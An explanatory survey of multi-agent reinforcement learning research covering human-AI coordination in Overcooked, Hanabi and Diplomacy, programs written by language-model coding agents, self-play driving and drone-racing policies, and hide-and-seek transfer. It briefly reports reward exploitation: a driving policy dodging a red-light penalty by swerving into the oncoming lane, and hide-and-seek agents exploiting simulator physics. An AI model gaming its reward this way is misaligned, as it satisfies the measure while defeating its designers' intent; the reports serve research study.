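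Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, succeeded with Cross-Environment Co-Play. They trained six partners by self-play in generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these frozen checkpoints, again in generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move, so accurate predictions require some model of the partner.

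One comparison of the methods used a simple foraging game in which two players must meet at one of two goals. All methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the partners and the locations were new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

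In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in one of two standard kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of them had. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had scored higher than Cross-Environment Cooperation when playing with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so it does not show which method scores highest.

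The new agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it is holding an onion, the nearer pot needs two more onions, and the farther pot needs one. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, since it can rely on the partner to bring the last onion. With a less trained partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

Combining the two kinds of variety may not explain the whole improvement. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar partners. The method also used at least seven training runs of three billion steps, compared with one for Cross-Environment Cooperation. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a single agent would do as well with the same total training.

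The most varied partners did not produce the best results either. The pool scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' choices differ in the same situation, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31. CoMeDi, a method designed to produce partners with different conventions, scored 0.43 but did worse with people.

### Staying close to human play

Varied partners can prepare an agent for many conventions, but nothing in their training favours the ones people use. Human regularisation supplies that information. It starts with an anchor policy τ, a network that has learned to imitate recorded human games. The agent then chooses its own policy π to maximise

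u(π) − λ KL(π, τ)

Here u is the agent's expected reward given how the others play, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor. Magnetic mirror descent uses a similar penalty, but its reference policy does not have to be human.

If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time. If the plans are equally good, the agent keeps the 90/10 split whatever λ is. If B is worth 0.1 points more, the agent chooses B about 23% of the time when λ is 0.1 and almost always when λ is 0.01. The agent therefore follows human habits when plans are equally good, as in the lever game, but can abandon a habit when another plan is better by enough.

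*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* used this objective in 2022 to train Diplodocus. During training, λ varied among the players, so some stayed close to human play and others pursued reward more freely. In real games, Diplodocus used a low λ for its own moves but still modelled some of the other players as typical humans.

The researchers held a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. An average player would again score 14.3%. BRBot had trained against players that simply imitated people, and DORA was the self-play agent described earlier.

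| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of λ. The results put Diplodocus at expert level, but with standard errors of three to four percentage points, they do not show that it was better than BRBot or the best humans. The difference was clearer in games among AI agents, where Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%.

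Starting from human data was not enough by itself. Another agent began with networks trained on human games, then learned by self-play without the penalty. Its moves became less human-like during training, and it scored only 15% in the games among AI agents. Similarly, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that simulated drivers drift away from human behaviour in self-play unless a penalty keeps them close to it.

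Self-play can also make up for gaps in human data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes Hanabi bots built to stand in for human partners in tests. The researchers first trained networks to imitate the play in more than 147,000 online games, but imitators often play badly in positions missing from their data. They therefore continued training by self-play to give the networks practice in a wider range of positions, with a penalty for departing from the imitator to preserve the human conventions.

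### Policies written by language models

In the main experiments of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. They did not train a network. The model could test the program in games against a copy of itself and revise it, but could not see the game's source code or search the internet. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

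Chirra and colleagues instructed the model to write a program that would work well with independently written partners and avoid private conventions. The model's only feedback came from self-play, so it had to judge for itself whether a program met these goals. They repeated the process six times per model, with differently worded instructions, and paired programs from separate runs.

The table shows average cross-play scores in the OvercookedV2 kitchens that require communication. The comparison column gives the best result among six earlier methods, including other-play and Fictitious Co-Play.

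| How a cook can learn the recipe | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the partner's cooking, simple kitchen | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| From the partner's cooking, wide kitchen | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| From a button, simple kitchen | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| From a button, ring kitchen | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| From signals agreed during play, simple kitchen | 7 | 155 | 172 |
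| From signals agreed during play, wide kitchen | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The improvement is proportionally largest in the last two kitchens. Some of the programs check for signs that their partner is using a different convention, then change their own behaviour to establish a new one.

Results in Hanabi were more mixed. The table shows average scores out of 25. The human-like bots come from Dizdarević and colleagues, and the convention bot is a community-built program that follows the basic H-Group conventions, a set of rules that many online players use.

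| Agent | With copies | Cross-play | With human-like bots | With convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1's program | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Fable 5.1's program, conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by Fable 5.1's program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The programs scored lower with copies of themselves than the trained network did, perhaps because it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints. The agent in the last row is a network trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices. This method is close to human regularisation, except that the anchor is a program based on written conventions instead of a network trained on recorded games. The resulting network did better than the program in every column.

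### Does the success come from human knowledge?

The language models had learned from vast amounts of human text before they wrote any programs. That text might have included solutions to these games, or the models might have used more general knowledge of how people coordinate.

Memorised solutions probably explain little of the success in Overcooked. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe their coordination problems, yet its programs beat every earlier method in all of them. In two new kitchens designed by Chirra and colleagues, Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for agents trained by ordinary self-play.

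General human knowledge is harder to rule out. In Hanabi, Fable's program scored 14.9 with the convention bot, almost three times as much as off-belief learning, even when the instructions did not include the conventions. Fable could also state most of the conventions when asked, so it had very likely learned them from text. But knowing the conventions was not enough to score well, since GPT-5.6 Sol could recall nearly as many and its programs averaged only 7.4 with the same bot.

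Most of what made the programs compatible was there before any self-play. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to write each program in one attempt, without testing it. Its cross-play scores still beat those of the best trained agents in nine of ten settings across Overcooked, Hanabi and Yokai, another cooperative card game. Testing and revision usually raised the scores further.

This could be general reasoning ability as well as human knowledge. More capable models wrote more compatible programs, but the instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models wrote programs that did much better with copies of themselves than with strangers. Ordinary self-play has no equivalent of an instruction to work well with strangers, because its reward comes only from games with copies.

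Cross-play may also overstate how compatible the programs would be with people. Separate runs of one model share the same pretraining, and models from different companies learned from much of the same text. They may therefore choose the same option for reasons a person would not share. The results with the human-like Hanabi bots partly address this concern, but no people took part in the study.

### What each remedy costs

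The methods also differ in what they need and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | Main cost | Evidence with people | New layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 33 training runs of a billion steps | Beat self-play | Scored zero |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | One run of three billion steps, and a layout generator | Beat Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T | Worked in 100 kitchens |
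| Cross-Environment Co-Play | At least seven such runs, and a layout generator | Best of six methods | Beat Cross-Environment Cooperation |
| Diplodocus | Human game records and self-play training | Expert level in Diplomacy | Not tested |
| Coding agents | Up to two hours per program, and access to a strong language model | None, only human-like bots | Worked, with a new program for each kitchen |

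Varying the environment is easy when a computer can generate many solvable versions of a task. At Jha and colleagues' top speed, three billion steps take about five hours on one GPU. This is harder in a game such as Diplomacy, where everyone plays on the same map. Records of human play are most useful there because they show which of many workable conventions people follow, but they may be scarce for a new game.

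Chirra and colleagues say that two subscriptions of about $200 a month are enough to reproduce their main experiments. The coding agents therefore look cheapest, though that price leaves out most of the cost of training the language models. Cross-Environment Cooperation uses one trained agent in every kitchen, but a program written by a coding agent for one kitchen might fail in the next, so this method relies on the language model to handle new layouts.

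## Self-play policies on new roads, in human traffic and on real machines

A driving policy that leaves its training simulator faces new road layouts, a car that responds differently to steering and braking, other drivers who did not train with it, and sensors that miss things the simulator reported perfectly. Any of these changes could cause a crash, so a good test result is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the test included.

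The minimax guarantee does not cover driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has mostly succeeded in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably not zero-sum. Both drivers lose in a crash, and driving also depends on conventions, such as who goes first at a junction.

### Gigaflow's randomised drivers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy on far more experience than earlier projects had used. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In less than ten days on one eight-GPU machine, these road users drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The policy never saw human driving during training.

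One small network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. To stop them all from behaving alike, the simulator gives each one its own size, handling and reward. For example, a road user that causes a collision at a speed of v metres per second loses

α + 0.1v

points, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is therefore between 1 and 4 points, which makes some drivers much more reckless than others. Similar random weights apply to leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable acceleration. Lengths range from 0.8 to 7 metres, and the response to steering and throttle ranges from 0.8 to 1.25 times the normal strength.

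Each road user is given its own settings but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities are hidden. The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. Developers can get a cautious driver by choosing high penalties, without retraining the network.

This resembles training with varied partners in Overcooked, but it needs only one training run. Because all the drivers share a network, though, they may also share conventions that the random weights don't affect.

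### Benchmark scores and the distance between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in three other simulators without further training. Most of the other vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Roads | Other vehicles | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
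|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Synthetic | Rule-based, with scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Four real cities | IDM, along lane centres | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Real US roads | IDM, along recorded human paths | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

A single policy beat systems that other teams had built or trained for each benchmark, which is strong evidence of transfer. But Gigaflow's training maps were stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps, so CARLA tested new traffic more than new roads. The mirrored maps probably gave the policy practice at driving on the left, which it needed for nuPlan's scenes from Singapore.

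In nuPlan and Waymax, the other vehicles started from positions recorded from human drivers, but a formula then controlled their speed. The results therefore show that the policy can handle several kinds of rule-based driver. They are weaker evidence that it can drive among human drivers, as the paper's abstract says it does, because people might hesitate, wave someone through or insist on going first.

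In Gigaflow's best-known result, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents. It controlled all 50 vehicles in each world, and every vehicle was set to drive safely. The researchers also removed the random errors in vehicle movement, used regular traffic lights, had the policy make decisions more often than in training, and made each car perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were. Like a self-play score in Hanabi, the result measures how well a policy performs with copies of itself, in this case careful copies under favourable conditions.

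Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with an average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison is weak evidence about safety on public roads, because human drivers have to share the road with other humans.

The Waymax results give a rough idea of how much the traffic matters. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each, or about 98 hours of driving. The researchers watched all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. That is still about one every 20 hours. Many of the scenes involve merging or turning across traffic, so they are probably harder than average driving, but the difference from 17.5 years is enormous.

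### The Tartu experiment

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, adapted Gigaflow's approach to the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to run a real self-driving car. They used a different simulator, PufferDrive, and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. They trained a transformer and a simpler network called Deep Sets, which summarises nearby objects and adds a memory of earlier moments.

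The table shows their CARLA results. The driving score combines the share of each route the car completed, given in brackets, with penalties for breaking rules.

| CARLA routes | Gigaflow | Tartu transformer | Tartu Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing routes | 93 (97%) | 29 (84%) | 30 (56%) |
| LAV | 99 (99%) | 17 (80%) | 27 (52%) |
| Longest6 | 92 (99%) | 23 (67%) | 18 (36%) |

The transformer's scores were low mostly because it lost points for breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow.

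Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no one to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign rather than at it. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to avoid collisions at junctions but not to obey the sign. This is unsurprising, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, and training included no penalty for driving past either.

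The training simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for crossing the line. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations, the car exploited a loophole in this rule. It moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and continued through the junction, which earned no penalty in training. Nearly all the other violations arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. It counts one if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line.

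Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its simulator modelled red lights in much the same way. They have no explanation for the difference.

### Relying on other drivers to give way

Some of the Tartu policy's habits work only if other drivers cooperate. To test this, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 situations in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases, the car on the main road gave way, even though the stop line was on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one case, so the policy apparently decided on some other basis.

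A human on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait, so this habit could cause a crash. In CARLA, two of the transformer's collisions happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. It also got stuck when it tried to overtake and met an oncoming car, because both cars braked and then neither moved out of the way.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases and otherwise stopped or passed behind them.

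During training, one driver's caution made little difference when the other driver was reckless. The Tartu simulator, like Gigaflow, gave each car a random collision penalty, with a weight between 0 and 1. Pairs with at least one weight below 0.1 should make up about 19% of all pairs, but they accounted for 49% of collisions.

### Why Gigaflow scored higher

The Tartu project differed from Gigaflow in many ways, so its results are not a clean test of whether Gigaflow's findings can be reproduced. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the Deep Sets network on 630 years, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow.

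Network size may not be the main reason, since Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger networks performed about the same. The amount of experience does not fully explain the difference either, since Deep Sets had eleven times as much as the transformer and completed less of the routes in all three sets. However, the two networks have different designs, and both had far less training than Gigaflow.

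The maps probably matter as well. Gigaflow was trained on versions of the CARLA maps, but the Tartu networks were not, and they sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns that they had room to finish. The missing stop-sign penalty also affected the scores. The researchers left it out partly because they do not want the car to stop at yield signs in Tartu when the road is clear.

The transformer looks much better in Waymax, where neither it nor Gigaflow had trained on the maps. It scored 96.4, compared with 99.2 for Gigaflow and at most 94.3 for the best specialist that Gigaflow had beaten. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised this score, which combines progress, collisions and leaving the road but ignores stop signs and red lights. By this measure, the transformer transferred fairly well to American roads after training only on a map of one Estonian city, but it collided in 2.2% of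 scenes, about five times as often as Gigaflow.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Sisask and colleagues suggest learning some rules from human data because it is hard to write rewards for them. For example, they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much data this takes. They trained a network to imitate a small amount of recorded driving, then regularised the self-play policy towards that network. Apart from this regularisation, the reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

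They then tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes. The policy drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table includes only collisions that the policy caused. A drive is successful if the car reaches its destination without being in any collision or leaving the road.

| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
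|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to a self-play policy's training cut its at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, but the policy also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. For comparison, an imitation-learning model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

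The collisions also became less severe with human data. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% for a policy with it. The number of such collisions fell from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes.

Much of this improvement may come from slowing down. Policies trained without human data finished a drive in 3.8 seconds on average, while those trained with it took 6.4 seconds. The basic reward encourages fast driving because reinforcement learning gives more weight to early rewards than to late ones. A penalty for speeding might therefore bring some of the same benefit, although human data also made the cars follow more human-like paths.

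The 30-minute figure excludes some of the human data, since training also used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. These are cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but they still give the simulator information about where people drive and where they are going. The test is also limited because the recorded drivers cannot react to the policy, whether by braking for it or by exploiting its caution. In the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

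Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a much stronger anchor, a large model trained on human driving data. If this reference model gives an action a probability of π_ref(a), the agent's reward is

r = r_task + w log π_ref(a)

where w sets how much human-likeness counts. An action that people often take therefore costs little, while a very unusual one costs a lot. A second penalty keeps the agent's full range of choices close to the reference model's.

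The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. Chang and colleagues' agent scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model they tested. It ran about ten times as fast as that imitation model. Cornelisse and colleagues' smaller anchor produced a similar gain, raising the score from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data. More data did not raise the score further.

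A driving model can be realistic without being safe. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model scored highest for realism, at 0.755, but collided more often than the self-play policies given at least 30 minutes of human data.

### New cities and camera images

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, also avoided human demonstrations but used real maps. They criticise Gigaflow for training on variations of a few synthetic maps, with no construction zones, crash scenes or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator adds these hazards and rule-based traffic to maps of real cities, and gives pedestrians, cars and trucks different physics. It also randomises vehicle sizes, handling and rewards in every episode.

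The resulting policies drove in cities they had not trained on and could drive on the left without being told to. One policy also scored highest on both the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive situations. These results support Gigaflow's main finding with a different simulator and more realistic roads.

The simulator's maps give a policy most of the information it needs to drive on the left, because they contain the direction of each lane. The reward penalises driving against that direction, and a policy that has learned to follow lane directions can do so on either side of the road. This is easier than working out an unwritten convention, such as when a local driver will let someone merge.

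All these policies receive a list of objects and road lines with exact or nearly exact positions. A real car has to infer these from its sensors, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply all the information Gigaflow's agents use. Gigaflow did cope with some errors in nuPlan and Waymax, where software had extracted the objects from real sensor data. Sisask and colleagues assumed perfect detection and expect they will have to add hidden objects and sensor errors before using their policy on the road.

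Another approach is to train directly on images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that shows each agent the road from its own viewpoint. Each training step takes more computation with images, so the agents learn by a method based on DAgger instead of reinforcement learning. In DAgger, the learner drives, a teacher gives the correct action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner imitates that action. This usually takes much less experience than trial and error.

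Pictura also produces images fast enough for self-play, but it draws only simple shapes, such as boxes and lane lines. A policy trained on these images learns to judge depth and deal with a limited view, but not to recognise a cyclist in the rain, so switching to a real camera would still be a large change.

### Racing drones against each other and a champion

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) used self-play in simulation to train agents to fly small quadrotors (drones with four propellers) around a 75-metre track with seven gates. The agents then controlled real drones, which reached 22 metres per second.

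In training, three-quarters of the agent's opponents were its own past versions, with recent ones more likely to be chosen. The rest came from a league of 20 fixed agents. Four of these had learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignored other drones. The other 16 were saved versions of four agents that had trained together. The simulator also modelled the air that each drone pushes downwards, which can disturb another drone flying below.

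Geles and colleagues compared training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Agents that had trained alone were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds a lap, but failed to finish most races. Agents that trained only with their own past versions completed about 80% of the course on average and took 5.06 seconds a lap. League training added different opponents, which made the agents both safer and faster than self-play alone. League agents completed more of the course than any other group and took 4.96 seconds a lap.

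The test somewhat favoured the league agents. Many of their opponents in the test were trained with the same methods as the fixed agents in their league, so the league agents had already faced these flying styles.

Agents that train together can learn habits that depend on the particular opponents they trained with. The four agents that trained together almost never collided with each other because each had settled on its own route through the course. When Geles and colleagues raced copies of one of these agents against each other, average completion fell to about 60%, presumably because the copies tried to take the same route.

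League agents also did worse when they faced more opponents than in training. They trained in groups of four and completed about 90% of the course when racing three copies of themselves. With eight drones on the track, they completed 56%, even though their network can process any number of opponents.

The researchers then put the agents on real drones without further training and raced them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows the average share of the three-lap course that each side completed before crashing or finishing.

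| Race | Number of races | League agents | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three agents | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four agents | 3 | 90.9% | – |
| One agent and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.3% |
| Three agents and Schaepper | 4 | 91.7% | 58.3% |

Replacing one of four agents with a human made almost no difference to how much of the course the others completed. The agents also finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. The competition probably caused his crashes, since he completed every solo trial and his fastest flying lap, 5.19 seconds, was close to the agents' 5.10. He said that falling behind at the start forces a pilot to take more risks.

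Nine races against one pilot is a small sample. If an agent completes five races in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Schaepper was also usually behind, which limited how often the agents had to react to him. Geles and colleagues note that in a two-drone race, the risk of a collision almost disappears once one drone is ahead.

A motion-capture system with 42 cameras gave the agents the position and speed of every drone, while Schaepper saw only his own drone's camera feed. The agents also trained and raced on a single track and would need retraining for another. The study therefore shows transfer from simulated to real flight and to a human opponent, but not to new courses or ordinary sensors.

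### Separating self-play from randomisation

Self-play can teach an agent about traffic, but if all the cars in training handle identically, it cannot teach the agent to drive a car that handles differently. Randomising how the cars handle can prepare it for that change. In the Tartu experiment, Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command in training by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which they hid from the policy. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

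Such a small variation probably helps because the same command no longer always turns the car by the same amount, so the policy has to learn to correct its course based on where the car actually goes. Geles and colleagues likewise varied the drones' thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and added delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Every agent in their real flights had trained this way, so the flights do not show how much the variation helped.

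The effect of random rewards is harder to separate from that of self-play because the rewards also change how the other drivers behave. Gigaflow's reckless and cautious drivers all use the same network, but they provide some of the variety that the drone league gets from separately trained agents. Gigaflow's success is therefore evidence for self-play with varied drivers rather than identical ones.

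Driving policies can also be trained by reinforcement learning without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained in 922,703 recorded scenes. In half of them the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, and in the other half it followed IDM. Both kinds of traffic are easy to produce, but recorded cars never react to the agent and IDM cars react only in simple ways.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained some driving agents with recorded traffic and others by self-play. The agents trained with recorded traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with such traffic, fewer than the self-play agents did. Their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove alongside copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues take this as a sign that training with traffic that reacts makes an agent more robust.

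## Whether competition produces broad competence

The driving policies and racing drones faced new roads, traffic and opponents, but their goals stayed the same. A harder test is to give an agent a different task. Some researchers hope that competition will prepare agents for this too, because an agent that must beat ever-better opponents may develop abilities useful outside the game.

### Skill at a game and efficiency at learning

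In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or giving the system huge amounts of practice. A fair comparison of systems therefore has to consider what each one knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones.

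Competitive skill is how well an agent scores against opponents in the game it trained on. Broad competence is the ability to do many different tasks, or to learn them quickly. Let A(n) be a trained agent's score on a new task after n steps of practice, and B(n) the score of an identical network that started from random weights. A(0) is what the agent can do without practice, and

A(n) − B(n)

is how much its earlier training helped it learn. Neither number shows that competition was the cause. To find that out, researchers also need an agent that trained for as long without opponents.

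### The argument for competition

The argument that competition leads to breadth has three premises, and each faces a serious objection.

One premise is that opponents who learn keep making the game harder. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum. They contrast it with a solitary version of Go, in which a player places black stones on a 19×19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner who finds it has nothing left to learn. An opponent who also improves can keep the game difficult for much longer on the same board.

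But progress can also stall or cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues present their idea as a hypothesis and suggest that the challenges grow more complex only under certain conditions.

The argument also assumes that winning eventually requires widely useful abilities. In a simulated physical world, catching an opponent may take navigation, memory and tool use. However, an agent only has to beat the opponents it meets, and a narrow trick may be enough. The adversary that beat KataGo, for example, was a beginner by human standards. Even when winning takes great skill, as in chess, that skill may be of little use elsewhere.

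Finally, the agent has to learn its abilities in a form that other tasks can use. A network might learn to move a box for any purpose, or only when doing so wins the game. The reward for winning is the same in both cases. The tic-tac-toe agent that lost every game after its blocked square moved had apparently learned the narrower kind of skill.

### Sumo wrestlers in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in four contests: a race to opposite goals, a runner against a blocker, sumo wrestling and a penalty kick. The agents were rewarded mainly for winning, yet they learned many moves that nobody had specified. Runners ducked under the blocker's raised arms, and kickers moved quickly from side to side to fool the defender.

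Competition alone could not teach the agents at first, because a humanoid that moves at random falls over long before it wins anything. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, the agents therefore also earned rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward, and these rewards gradually shrank to zero. Agents that kept the rewards throughout training lost to agents that did not. For example, kickers that kept the rewards carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

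Bansal and colleagues then tested whether a sumo agent could stay on its feet with no opponent and in simulated wind, which it had never experienced. They compared it with an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent. The table shows the average number of steps before each agent fell.

| Wind force | Sumo agent | Walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
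| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The sumo agent stayed up about twice as long as the walking agent in the three weaker winds, but its advantage was much smaller in the strongest. Its skill transferred to a new situation, though a fairly similar one, since wind pushes a body much as a wrestler does. The walking agent had presumably had little practice at resisting pushes. A better comparison would be an agent that trained alone while the simulator pushed it at random. If that agent did as well as the sumo agent, the advantage would have come from practice at being pushed rather than from having an opponent.

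The same experiments also produced narrow agents. Kickers that trained with the ball in one place did badly when the starting positions varied, and agents that trained for a long time against one opponent did worse against opponents from other runs. Kickers never learned to kick if the positions varied widely from the start, so the researchers had to increase the variation gradually.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

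*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known test of the autocurriculum argument, a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can drag objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders gain a point if they are all out of sight and lose a point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

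No reward depended on touching the objects, but the agents learned to use them in a series of strategies and counter-strategies:

| New strategy | Games played, approximately |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from their shelter | 110 million |
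| Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before they build | Later |

This is good evidence that learning opponents can keep raising the difficulty, at least for a while. Baker and colleagues expect that agents in this environment would not get beyond the six strategies, however long they trained.

The evidence that winning requires useful abilities is mixed. Building a shelter and climbing a ramp are recognisable uses of tools, but riding a box works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along when they aren't touching the ground. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders protected the food by pushing the seekers into a corner during the preparation time, when the seekers couldn't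 move, and walling them in with boxes.

### What carried over from hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues tested transfer directly with five single-agent tasks that used the same kinds of object and the same controls as hide-and-seek. They compared hide-and-seek agents with networks that started from random weights and with agents pretrained by count-based exploration, in which an agent has no opponents and earns a reward for reaching situations it has rarely visited.

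| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
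| Object Counting | Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Shelter Construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The Shelter Construction result is the most surprising, because the agents had played hundreds of millions of rounds of a game in which hiders build shelters, yet this did not help them learn to build one for a different purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled with the game in which they had learned them, and that further training could not easily separate the two. Where the agents did better, they may have been reusing the network's general representation of objects and places rather than any particular skill.

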